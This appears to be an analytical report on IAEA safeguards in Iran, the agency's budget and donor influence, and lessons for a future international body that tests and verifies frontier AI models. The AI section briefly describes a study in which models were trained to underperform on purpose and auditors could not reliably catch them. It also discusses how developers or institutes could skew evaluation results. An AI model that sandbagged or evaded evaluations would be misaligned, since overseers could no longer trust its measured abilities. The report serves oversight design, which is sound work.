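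Iran blames the lost monitoring on the countries that attacked it. Its ambassador told the Board in November 2026 that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by PressTV, an Iranian state television channel. Iran told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. It was also worried about confidentiality because the United States had offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

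The attacks caused the original interruption, and a government that expects more bombing has an obvious reason not to reveal where its uranium is, but the IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Danger to inspectors doesn't fully explain the refusal, since Iran admitted them to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in June and September 2026, even though an attack that spring had damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Bushehr was the only site they inspected in the autumn quarter. At the November Board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany insisted there was no technical reason to keep inspectors away from the bombed sites.

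The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, but by December 2026 it had been unable to check Iran's stock of more than ten for almost 18 months. If inspectors return, they will need only days to weigh and sample whatever Iran shows them. If the total is 50 kg short, they will have to find out whether the bombing scattered the missing uranium, whether it is under rubble, or whether someone moved it. To do that, they will need to dig at the sites, see Iran's records and question the people who were there.

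## Paying for the work and judging whether donors steer it

Inspectors who return to Iran's bombed sites will need new cameras, seals and protective equipment, and the IAEA has little spare money for them. Its regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, the same as in 2025, and covers work ranging from cancer care to reactor safety. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million to verification, or 39% of the portion for running costs.

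The IAEA had proposed raising its budget by 3.8% a year to keep up with prices. Its member states insisted on holding it at the same number of euros, a policy known as zero nominal growth, and so cut €51.0 million from the two-year plan.

### What dues pay for and what donors pay for

The IAEA plans more work than its dues can cover. It lists the rest as "unfunded", which means it will happen only if someone volunteers the money. For verification in 2026, the figures are:

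| | From dues | Sought from donors | Donors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs | €171.4 million | €40.2 million | 19% |
| Major equipment and other capital projects | €1.0 million | €11.1 million | 92% |

Dues therefore pay for most of the daily work of inspection but almost none of the large purchases. Verification still depends less on donors than the nuclear security programme does. That programme helps states guard nuclear material against theft and sabotage, and the IAEA relies on donors for 85% of its money. Donors' share is probably larger than these figures, because the IAEA's accounts may never record the help a government gives by analysing swipes in its own laboratory or lending a power station for a course.

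Equipment and training suffer most from a flat budget because the IAEA can postpone them. Staff costs are €324.1 million, or 74% of the running costs, which leaves €112 million for everything else. If staff costs rise by 2% in a year and the budget doesn't, the extra €6.5 million comes out of that €112 million, a cut of almost 6%. Inflation then reduces what the remainder can buy. The IAEA can leave posts vacant, as it has done, but it must still carry out the inspections its agreements require and pay its share of the upkeep of its headquarters. It can postpone buying a new detector year after year. Donors also like to pay for detectors and courses because these have a clear price and an end date.

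*Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), an opinion article in the Australian journal Pearls and Irritations, attributes the policy of flat budgets to the Geneva Group, an informal club of the largest, mostly Western contributors to UN bodies. In the 1980s the group began to insist that budgets grow no faster than prices, and later that they not grow at all. The IAEA's members agreed to a phased increase in 2003, mostly for safeguards, but they have rarely been so generous since. Governments paid voluntarily for programmes they considered vital.

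A voluntary contribution gives a donor more control than an increase in the regular budget, but less work for its money. Suppose a state pays a quarter of the dues. If all members agreed to raise the budget by €40 million, the increase would cost that state €10 million. If the state gives the €10 million voluntarily instead, the IAEA can do only €10 million of extra work, but the state chooses the work.

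The United States has long been the largest voluntary donor. Around 2020, Congress set aside roughly $90 million a year for voluntary contributions to the whole agency, only part of which went to safeguards. China has also become a significant donor, and Japan, Canada, Britain, Germany and the European Commission regularly support safeguards.

### The cost of replacing old equipment

The safeguards department's €259 million of equipment would cost about €26 million a year to replace if it lasted ten years on average, and about €17 million if it lasted fifteen.

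The IAEA's plan is close to the lower figure. The agency expects to spend €93.2 million between 2026 and 2035 on replacing its most critical safeguards assets, such as surveillance systems, hand-held detectors and mass spectrometers, and says this is about 52% of all forecast replacement costs. The total would be about €179 million, or €18 million a year, which implies that the equipment lasts 14 or 15 years. That is plausible for a mass spectrometer but long for a camera or a computer, so the actual cost may well be higher.

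The bill also varies a lot from year to year. The critical assets need €5.4 million in 2027 but €18.8 million in 2034. To cover these peaks, the IAEA has a capital fund that can carry money over between years. The fund receives the capital part of the dues and anything left over from running costs. But the IAEA spent 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026), so almost nothing was left over.

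When the IAEA published the budget, it had no funding for the €13.8 million that the critical assets need in 2026 and 2027. The most urgent purchases include portable gamma detectors and a new mass spectrometer for Seibersdorf. So even the IAEA's own laboratory, its best protection against bad results from elsewhere, needs donors to stay up to date.

New plants add costs on a schedule the IAEA does not set. A Japanese company is building a factory at Rokkasho to make reactor fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides. The IAEA needs €5.7 million in 2026 and 2027, mainly for monitoring equipment there, and dues will cover about €2 million. Regardless of who pays for the equipment, inspectors must have it working when the plant starts handling plutonium.

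### The cash crisis of 2025–26

Even with an approved budget, the IAEA can't pay salaries until its members pay their dues. In November 2025, Director General Rafael Grossi warned the Board that late payments had left the agency short of cash. All EU member states had paid in full by then, according to the *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025).

Members still owed €124.2 million in regular-budget dues when the IAEA closed its accounts for 2025. This was about 28% of a year's dues, and the European Union called the increase "unprecedented". The IAEA had meanwhile spent almost its entire budget, so it must have used up much of its cash. Its reserve for late payments, the Working Capital Fund, held only about €15 million, less than two weeks of regular spending.

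In June 2026 Grossi told the Board that the IAEA could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not yet paid for the year, including some with the largest dues, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Pearls and Irritations reports that Grossi also warned that the agency could not meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon. The United States and China together account for 45% of the budget, and both have increasingly paid late.

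Grossi's warning about legal obligations matters because safeguards agreements bind the IAEA as well as the states. If the IAEA cancelled inspections in Japan for lack of money, it might be unable to draw a conclusion about Japan's nuclear material, even though Japan pays in full and on time.

Grossi had given a similar warning in 2023, when he told the Board he did not know if he could pay salaries in a month's time (World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*). In response, members paid enough to restore the agency's finances in 2024 but did not fix the underlying problem.

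The IAEA did not shut down in August 2026. Its inspectors visited Bushehr in September, and its safeguards symposium went ahead in November. It is unclear how much the United States and China still owed in early December. The IAEA has been working on a proposal to enlarge the Working Capital Fund, but a fund of €50 million would cover only about six weeks.

American arrears have also hurt the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which does for chemical weapons roughly what the IAEA does for nuclear ones. In November 2026 it was short a quarter of its €83 million budget, mostly because of the United States, and might have to pause destroying banned munitions in Syria, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). A month earlier, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) noted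 that the State Department considered two such agencies directly useful to American national security.

### How dues can give a payer leverage

Members can't attach conditions to compulsory dues as they can to gifts, but a large payer can pay late. Under the Statute, a member loses its vote only when it owes at least as much as its dues for the previous two years. The United States pays about a quarter of the total, or roughly €110 million a year. It could owe nearly €220 million, about half of the regular budget, and still vote on how the IAEA spends other members' dues. Missing a single year's payment would leave a gap about as large as the regular budget's entire non-staff spending.

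A donor that cancels a gift usually stops one project, whereas a large payer that withholds its dues puts the whole agency at risk. When the IAEA's General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation in September 1982, the American delegates walked out and the United States suspended its payments. It resumed them in 1983, after the IAEA had confirmed that Israel could take part fully. The pressure worked, although the dispute was about membership rather than inspectors' findings.

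It is harder to show that anyone was trying to steer the IAEA in 2025 and 2026. Pearls and Irritations describes the payment delays as "bullying behaviour" but gives no example of a demand attached to them. The United States has long paid UN bodies late in the year, partly because its own financial year starts in October.

The two late payers, the United States and China, also want different things from the IAEA on Iran. On 10 June 2026 the Board approved an American draft resolution ordering Iran to account for its enriched uranium and admit inspectors. The vote was 21 to 3 with 10 abstentions, and China voted against, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure* (2026). If both countries were withholding money to influence the IAEA's work on Iran, they were trying to move it in opposite directions. A general reluctance to pay is a likelier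 explanation, though it harms the inspections just as much.

### Five questions about independence

An inspectorate can depend heavily on a government without taking its side. To judge how much a supplier could steer the work, it helps to ask who sets the priorities, who can check the results, who can withdraw the help, how quickly the IAEA could replace it, and who sees the data.

| | Laboratories | Instruments | Staff | Money |
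|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the priorities? | The IAEA chooses the samples | The IAEA ranks its needs; donors choose which to meet | The IAEA sets the tasks; donors choose which posts to fund | Member states for dues; donors for gifts |
| Who can check a result? | Seibersdorf and rival national laboratories | IAEA specialists and outside reviewers | Colleagues, except where bomb designs are secret | The external auditor |
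| Who can withdraw the help? | The laboratory's government | The donor, or a state that removes the equipment | The donor, when an appointment ends | Any large payer |
| How fast could the IAEA replace it? | Two to five years to qualify a laboratory | Often several years | Months to years, and longest for weapons experts | Quickly, but only if other states pay more |
| Who sees the data? | The laboratory, without the name of the site | The IAEA, and its partners if they share the equipment | It depends on the post | Donors see reports on their projects |

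The laboratories do best on checking results, because they use coded labels, control samples and cross-checks between countries. Their main weakness is that a government could withdraw its laboratory at any time. The main danger for funding is similar, since donors could stop giving. The external auditor, currently India's Comptroller and Auditor General, can check how the IAEA spent a donation but can't require anyone to donate.

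Borrowed staff raise the opposite concern. The IAEA can usually manage without one expert for a while, but a disloyal one could do serious harm from inside. Instruments fall between the two. Weapons expertise raises the most concern because it is hard both to check and to replace.

The answers about priorities also depend on who sits on the Board. Each year the Board designates members from the countries "most advanced in nuclear technology", according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). In practice these always include the United States, Russia and China. A large contributor with a seat on the Board can therefore help hold down the regular budget and then pay separately for the work it favours.

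These answers show only where a supplier could steer the IAEA. The best test of whether any has done so is a dispute in which the largest funder badly wanted a particular finding.

### Contradicting the United States over Iraq

In early 2003 the American government was arguing for war with Iraq, and the IAEA could test two of the government's main claims about nuclear weapons.

One was about high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA said they were for gas centrifuges, although centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy doubted it. Iraq said they were for artillery rockets. IAEA inspectors found finished rockets of the same diameter, 81 mm, and studied Iraq's designs and purchasing records, which helped explain why Iraq had asked for the precise dimensions that the CIA considered suspicious. The tubes' walls were also much thicker than a centrifuge rotor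 needs. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Security Council that the IAEA had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets.

The other claim was that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa. It rested partly on documents that appeared to show a deal with Niger for about 500 tonnes a year. The IAEA asked for the documents in December 2002 and got copies from the United States in February. Its staff soon found mistakes in them through ordinary internet searches. One letter dated 2000, for example, carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. ElBaradei told the Council that the documents were not authentic and that outside experts agreed.

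On 16 March Vice President Dick Cheney said in a television interview that ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began four days later. The White House later admitted that the uranium claim should not have been in the president's January speech.

The IAEA relied on the United States for about a quarter of its dues and for many of its experts and instruments, yet it publicly contradicted the American government on a question of war. This is strong evidence that money did not decide the agency's findings. The IAEA was able to contradict the government because its own centrifuge specialists could assess the tubes, and checking the letter required only a list of Niger's ministers.

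The United States still controlled the timing, because the IAEA could not test the documents until it received them. If the copies had arrived in December, ElBaradei could have exposed the forgery before the president's speech.

### Choosing the Director General

The United States then tried to prevent ElBaradei from serving a third term, citing a Geneva Group policy that heads of international organisations should serve no more than two. In December 2004 The Washington Post reported that American officials had been listening to his telephone calls with Iranian diplomats, hoping to find something to use against him. But no rival candidate came forward, and few other governments supported the campaign. In June 2005 the United States gave up, and the Board reappointed ElBaradei by consensus.

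The United States, the largest payer, therefore couldn't remove a head it disliked. In 2009, however, the Board narrowly chose the successor Washington preferred, the Japanese diplomat Yukiya Amano. In an October 2009 cable that WikiLeaks later published, American diplomats in Vienna reported that Amano had described himself as "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision, including senior appointments and the handling of Iran.

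This is the best documentary evidence of bias at the top of the IAEA, but it is a second-hand account of a private conversation. Amano was about to become Director General and had good reason to reassure the agency's largest contributor, and diplomats like to report that their contacts are helpful. Still, a Director General has real influence over appointments and the handling of Iran, so the remark can't be dismissed as politeness.

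The IAEA published the 2011 annex on Iran's past weapons work while Amano was director general. The Guardian reported in March 2012 that several former IAEA officials had accused him of a pro-Western bias and of relying too much on intelligence from a few governments.

Amano's later record fits the accusation less well, because he didn't deliver the findings Washington wanted when it turned against the nuclear deal with Iran. In October 2017, President Donald Trump refused to certify the deal. Amano responded that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments, and the IAEA continued to report this after the United States left the deal in 2018.

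### Accusations from Iran and Russia

Israel attacked Iran in 2025 the day after the Board found Iran in non-compliance, which led Iranian officials to make a more serious accusation, that the IAEA had given Israel a pretext. The timing makes their anger understandable, but it doesn't show that anything in Grossi's report to the Board was false. Grossi also said publicly, within a week of the first attack, that inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon, which didn't help the governments that bombed Iran.

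Russia's recent objections are mostly legal. In June 2026 China, Iran and Russia's *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation* (2026) argued that a Board agenda item on Iran was no longer relevant because the Security Council resolution behind it had expired in October 2025. Ulyanov (2026), in *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation to the International Organizations*, added that Grossi's report under that item was legally invalid. These objections concern whether Grossi should have written the report, and neither depends on whether its measurements are correct.

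At the same meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany praised the IAEA's work as "professional, independent, and impartial" (France, Germany, the UK and the United States' *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026)). Their praise proves no more than Russia's criticism, since both sides cared about the consequences of the report they were judging. Cases in which the IAEA displeased its supporters are better evidence of whether donors steer it. Besides Iraq, these include the 2005 swipe results, which largely supported Iran's account of where its highly enriched uranium particles came from.

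But these were all famous disputes with many people watching. Someone who wanted to influence the IAEA quietly would try to keep a question from coming up, which would leave much less evidence.

### Who decides where inspectors look

Governments have much more influence over which questions the IAEA investigates than over the answers it gives. For example, IAEA inspectors found uranium at places linked to the Iranian archive after following a lead from Israel. A state without spies or good satellites can seldom provide such a lead, and a state that has them is unlikely to report its friends.

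The budget also gives donors a way to affect what the IAEA examines. Besides its work under safeguards agreements, the agency takes on verification tasks that states request and the Board approves. Dues provide €3.2 million for these tasks in 2026, and the IAEA is seeking another €5.0 million from donors, so a task that no donor wants to fund may have to wait.

The Board has the most direct influence over what happens after a finding. In 2004 South Korea, an American ally, admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000, some of it to 77%. The IAEA investigated and published the results, and ElBaradei called the matter a "serious concern". The Board did not find South Korea in non-compliance or refer it to the Security Council, though it later did both with Iran. There were good reasons to treat the two countries differently. South Korea had reported the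 experiments itself and they involved only about 0.2 grams of uranium, while Iran had hidden a much larger programme for 18 years. Still, the Board might have treated a country with fewer friends among its members more harshly.

Some of the unevenness that critics complain about has nothing to do with donors. Iran often points out that the IAEA does not inspect Israel's nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA has no right to, because Israel has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and more money from other countries would not change that.

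Within the treaty, the rules of acquisition path analysis limit favouritism because the IAEA must set its detection goals by the same standards for every state with the broader conclusion. The rules give much less protection when a government gives the IAEA a tip about an undeclared site. The IAEA could make steering easier to notice by telling the Board each year how many of its special inquiries began with information from governments, and how many governments supplied it. It could do this without naming sources or targets.

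## Building technical capacity for an international AI body

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement that Finland's president published in September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards and "enable verification". Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time. The new institution would have to rely on outside technical help even more than the IAEA does. It would start without a laboratory, and some of its help would probably come from the companies whose models it had to judge.

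An international AI body could have two different jobs. It might test models, for example to find out whether one can break into computer networks by itself. Or it might verify an agreement that limits AI development, by checking that nobody is secretly training a forbidden model. The second job is closer to the IAEA's work of accounting for plutonium.

### What exists in late 2026

National AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. One of the best known, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was founded in 2023 and belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with institutes or offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The members founded the network in November 2024 with "AI Safety Institutes" in its name. They renamed it in December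 2025, when the UK became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

The network completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, keep logs, and get the best performance out of a model (elicitation). The guidance is non-binding advice for outside evaluators.

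The members have also run three joint testing exercises. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, as Australia's Department of Industry describes in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists every member except the United States among the participants.

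One part of the third exercise, led by Singapore, used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to test whether two models would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Two other models graded the results, and people checked the grades. The grading models disagreed with the people in about 23% and 28% of cases and were too lenient in most languages. An inspectorate that let AI grade its tests to save money would therefore have missed a good deal of unsafe behaviour.

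In the other part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two models hacking tasks. They agreed on standard settings of ten attempts per task and at most 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. Each institute then changed different settings. Doubling the token limit hardly helped either model. Making the output more random reduced one model's accuracy and barely affected the other's. The models had run into bugs in the test computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed.

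The institutes cooperated closely because they wanted to improve their methods, not to reach a verdict on the models. For an inspectorate, they would have to work separately and compare their results only at the end.

A UN scientific panel of 40 experts, who the United Nations says serve in a personal capacity, assesses the evidence on AI. The panel cannot set rules, and it noted in its first report that companies still run many of the safety assessments of their own products (The Next Web, 2026). Critics want to know how the panel will stay independent of industry and states. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* considers this an open question.

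On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for talks on a framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the framework would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. Guterres wanted the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), but he leaves office at the end of December. The next day, he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

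Two weeks earlier, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They promised to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and recognised that the network of institutes could help. The developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The US government has its own framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which is also voluntary (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026).

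### What the proposals specify

Proposals for an international AI agency usually describe its powers in more detail than its staff or equipment. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) argues that states could make AI agreements about as verifiable as nuclear ones, but only if they prepare well in advance. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes four possible bodies. One would set standards and could monitor compliance. Another, the AI Safety Project, would give leading researchers a lot of computing power and access to companies' most advanced models.

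Baker and four co-authors returned to verification in 2025 and described six largely independent methods. These included security features inside AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and programmes for whistleblowers. They warned that nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested many of these technologies.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Any cluster with more computing power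 than 16 H100s (AI chips introduced in 2022) would have to be in a monitored facility.

These limits serve the same purpose as the IAEA's significant quantity. How quickly a cluster could break them follows from

training time = total calculations ÷ (number of chips × calculations per second per chip).

An H100 chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and a typical training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, sixteen chips would take 18 days to reach 10^22 calculations and about five years to reach 10^24. A hidden cluster of 1,600 chips would reach 10^24 in 18 days. Inspectors would therefore have to notice if 1,600 chips went missing, which takes bookkeeping, customs records and hardware engineering. They would not need to know how to build a frontier model, just as IAEA inspectors can account for plutonium without designing bombs. Faster chips and more efficient training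 methods would shorten these times, so someone would have to keep revising the limits.

The ban on dangerous research would be harder to verify. Inspectors would need people from the leading AI companies to judge whether a piece of code was a forbidden experiment or an ordinary improvement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a much larger institution that would develop advanced AI itself. It estimated that this "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, would cost about €30 to 35 billion over its first three years. The average annual cost would be roughly 25 times the IAEA's annual regular budget.

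### A core team with its own computers

The IAEA can check disputed results at Seibersdorf. An AI body would similarly need a permanent team of evaluators who could repeat disputed tests on computers that no company or government could switch off.

The team could afford the computing if it only had to run models that others had trained. With the settings from the 2025 exercise, a test of 200 tasks with ten attempts each would use at most 5 billion tokens, which would cost $25,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. Tasks that take an agent days might cost a hundred times as much, or $2.5 million per test. An agency of the IAEA's size could still pay for a few dozen such tests a year.

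Access to the models is a harder problem. If the evaluators use a model on the company's servers, the company may see their questions and can cut off their access. If the company gives them the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, they can study it freely but become a target for spy agencies that want a copy.

Sealed computers may let evaluators test an AI model without seeing inside it or showing the developer their questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial of this kind of testing at Google DeepMind, using cryptographically secure environments. As with the similar information barrier for warheads, the difficulty is that both sides must trust one device.

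Leading AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access, but Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns that access doesn't guarantee useful results. A company could, for example, allow too little time or too few attempts. For a core team to be effective, the member states would have to write its right of access into law, including how long the access lasts and which version of the model it covers. Like the analysts at Seibersdorf, the team would also need routine work to stay in practice.

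### National institutes that test the same model

The equivalent of the IAEA's laboratory network would be several institutes that test the same model without seeing one another's results. This is easier in one respect than analysing swipes, because every institute can get an identical copy of the model, while two laboratories never receive exactly the same dust. If the institutes' results differ by more than chance, the difference must come from how they tested the model.

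A model's origin is harder to hide. Only a few companies make frontier models, and people who use these models every day would probably recognise one by its style. Coded labels would therefore do little to stop an institute from favouring its own country's companies.

Control samples would be more useful. The core team could send the institutes an older model with well-known abilities, or one it had trained to conceal an ability, and see what they reported. Researchers from UK AISI and other organisations tried something similar in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team could not reliably identify those, so an international body that required institutes to pass such a test in 2025 might not have found any that qualified.

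The institutes would also have to be free to publish results that embarrassed their own governments. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that includes the American institute, said the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in discussions with the network. That is normal for a government agency and doesn't mean the institute would falsify a test. But American and Chinese companies would be unlikely to accept findings from an institute in the other country.

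The IAEA's network includes both American and Russian laboratories, but the AI network has no similar pair of rivals because China is not a member. In 2025, Chinese institutions set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. An international body would need that association or another Chinese institute to take part.

### Donated tools and computing time

Evaluators already share a good deal of software. Institutes and companies in several countries use Inspect, UK AISI's open-source program for running AI tests. Open code is easier to examine than a sealed camera, but the body would still need its own programmers to examine it.

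If all the institutes used the same program, they could all make the same mistake. Suppose a model fails 60% of its tasks, and a bug in the test computer is involved in 40% of those failures, the upper end of the range in the 2025 exercise. The bug then affects 24% of all tasks. Every institute may report too low a score, and the score will look reliable because they all agree.

Donors could also provide test questions. The journalist Alexandra Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST will provide exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Such data are valuable because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. An international body could rely on scores from a donor's secret questions only if the donor let the core team read the questions.

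A donor can cut off computing time overnight, unlike most gifts to the IAEA. A donated detector, for example, keeps working after the donor loses interest. At the Barbados summit where Guterres spoke, participants proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies pay for regional pools of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models (Xinhua). These pools could help smaller countries do their own tests. For inspections, the body would need suppliers in at least two countries and enough money to rent computers elsewhere if a supplier withdrew.

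### When a developer pays for the test

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows what can go wrong when a developer pays for a test. Epoch AI, an American research group, released it in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems whose answers a computer could check. At first, the best models solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%.

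Around the same day, Epoch added a note to its paper that OpenAI had supported the work. Few people noticed until a post on an internet forum drew attention to it in January 2025. Epoch then confirmed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Its contract had prevented it from saying so earlier, and some of the mathematicians had not known either. According to Epoch, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

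Epoch admitted that it should have insisted on telling its contributors, and explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. As a remedy, Epoch prepared a holdout set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. A much lower score on these 50 than on the rest would suggest that a model had learned the other answers in advance.

The remedy was useful but could detect only a large effect. If a model's real ability is 25%, the standard deviation of the difference between its scores on 250 ordinary problems and 50 held-out ones is

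√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50) ≈ 6.7 percentage points.

Evaluators could therefore be confident that something was wrong only if the gap exceeded about 13 points. They would probably have missed a leak that raised a score from 25% to 33%.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got about 10%. The difference from OpenAI's December score had innocent explanations. The public model was not the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably let its model think for longer, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained on the answers. But outsiders had trouble judging the December score because OpenAI had announced it and also owned the test.

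An international body could avoid most of this by disclosing who funds a test before anyone uses it and by never giving developers the answers. It would still need funding from elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports many questions about the field's independence and the state of its science.

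### Secondees from institutes and companies

An AI body would find it even harder than the IAEA to match technology companies' salaries, so it would have to borrow some specialists. Those from national institutes would resemble the IAEA's cost-free experts. The body could limit conflicts of loyalty by paying them itself and choosing among candidates from several countries.

Company employees know more about how frontier models work, but their conflicts of interest are worse. Many own shares in their employer, and the value of those shares could depend on a test result. A secondee who remembers the test questions could also help the employer prepare its next model for them. The body would have to keep company secondees away from their employer's models, its competitors' models and any questions still in use. They could still build tools and train the permanent staff, but they could do very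 little testing.

### An illustrative test

Suppose an agreement requires extra security for any model that can solve more than 35% of a set of difficult hacking tasks. A company in country A has a new model. The international body has a core team of 30 people and qualified institutes in countries A, B, C and D. It asks the institutes in A, B and C to test the model and keeps the one in D in reserve.

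1. The core team prepares 1,000 secret tasks. It gives 200 to each of the three institutes, uses 200 itself and sets aside the last 200.
2. Each tester receives the same version of the model, along with a control model whose abilities the core team already knows.
3. After four weeks, all the testers submit their scores and complete logs on the same day, before they learn anyone else's result.
4. If the highest and lowest scores are no more than 12 points apart, the body averages all four.
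5. If the gap is larger, the core team repeats the highest scorer's method on the 200 tasks it set aside. If the high score holds up, the body adopts it.
6. The body publishes the final score, and any institute that disagrees may publish its reasons.

The 12-point limit allows for differences between testers' scores that arise by chance. If the model's real score is 30%, a tester's result on 200 random tasks has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. With four equally skilled testers, the gap between the highest and lowest scores will exceed 12 points about one time in twenty.

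Now suppose A gets 29%, B 47%, C 31% and the core team 30%. The average is about 34%, just under the limit, so a body that averaged the scores would let the model pass. But B's result is 18 points above the lowest. The core team checks B's logs and finds that B gave the model better hacking tools. The team then repeats B's method on the 200 new tasks and gets 45%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the model needs the extra security.

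This rule differs from how a chemist would treat four measurements of a uranium sample, which are usually best averaged because their errors go in both directions. A model can easily score too low because the tester gave it poor tools or stopped too soon, but it is very unlikely to solve 45% of new tasks by luck. If the core team had got only 30%, it would have looked for a mistake at B, such as lenient grading or leaked tasks.

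A's low score doesn't prove that it wanted to protect a local company, since C and the core team scored about the same. If A got the usual score on the control model, its methods probably work, although an institute that recognised the control could still cheat.

If A's government then withdraws its institute in protest, the result stands because the core team already has the logs, and D takes A's place in the next test. The body loses much more if the government also forbids its companies to submit models. It could then only announce that it can't draw a conclusion about those models, as the IAEA did about material at Iranian facilities.

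Other members would need to have agreed on a response. French President Emmanuel Macron has argued that accepting the Paris Call's principles should be a condition for access to markets (allAfrica). If members banned the sale of untested models, companies in A would have good reason to lobby their government to stay. This would probably work against a small country, but it would be less convincing against the United States, because businesses in the other member states would lose access to some of the best models.

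### Where the comparison with nuclear inspection strains

The IAEA borrows weapons knowledge from governments that have had it for decades. But the most capable AI models come from a few companies in the United States and China, and much of what their engineers know has never reached a government laboratory. The IAEA could also keep what it learned about centrifuges from borrowed specialists, because centrifuges change slowly. An engineer who left a frontier AI company for an international body would probably be out of date within a year or two, so the body would have to keep borrowing specialists.

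Its tests would become outdated just as fast. In the July 2025 exercise the institutes used Cybench, a set of hacking problems from 2024. By February 2026 Anthropic had reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could solve practically all of them. If an AI body took as long to approve tests as the IAEA takes to qualify a laboratory or authorise an instrument, the tests would no longer be useful by the time it approved them. It would do better to check institutes every few months with new control models and to retire tests on a schedule.

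Dangerous ability in an AI model is harder to measure than nuclear material. Chemists can buy plutonium with a certified composition to check their methods, but nobody can supply a model with a certified amount of dangerous ability. The body could freeze a copy of an older model and ask every institute to test it regularly. If an institute's score changed, its method must have changed. This would help keep the testers consistent, but it can't show that 35% is the point at which a model becomes dangerous. To set such a limit well, researchers would need evidence from outside the test, such as trials that compare what novices can do with and without the model. Even the IAEA's 8 kg figure for plutonium is disputed, though the physics behind it is far better understood.

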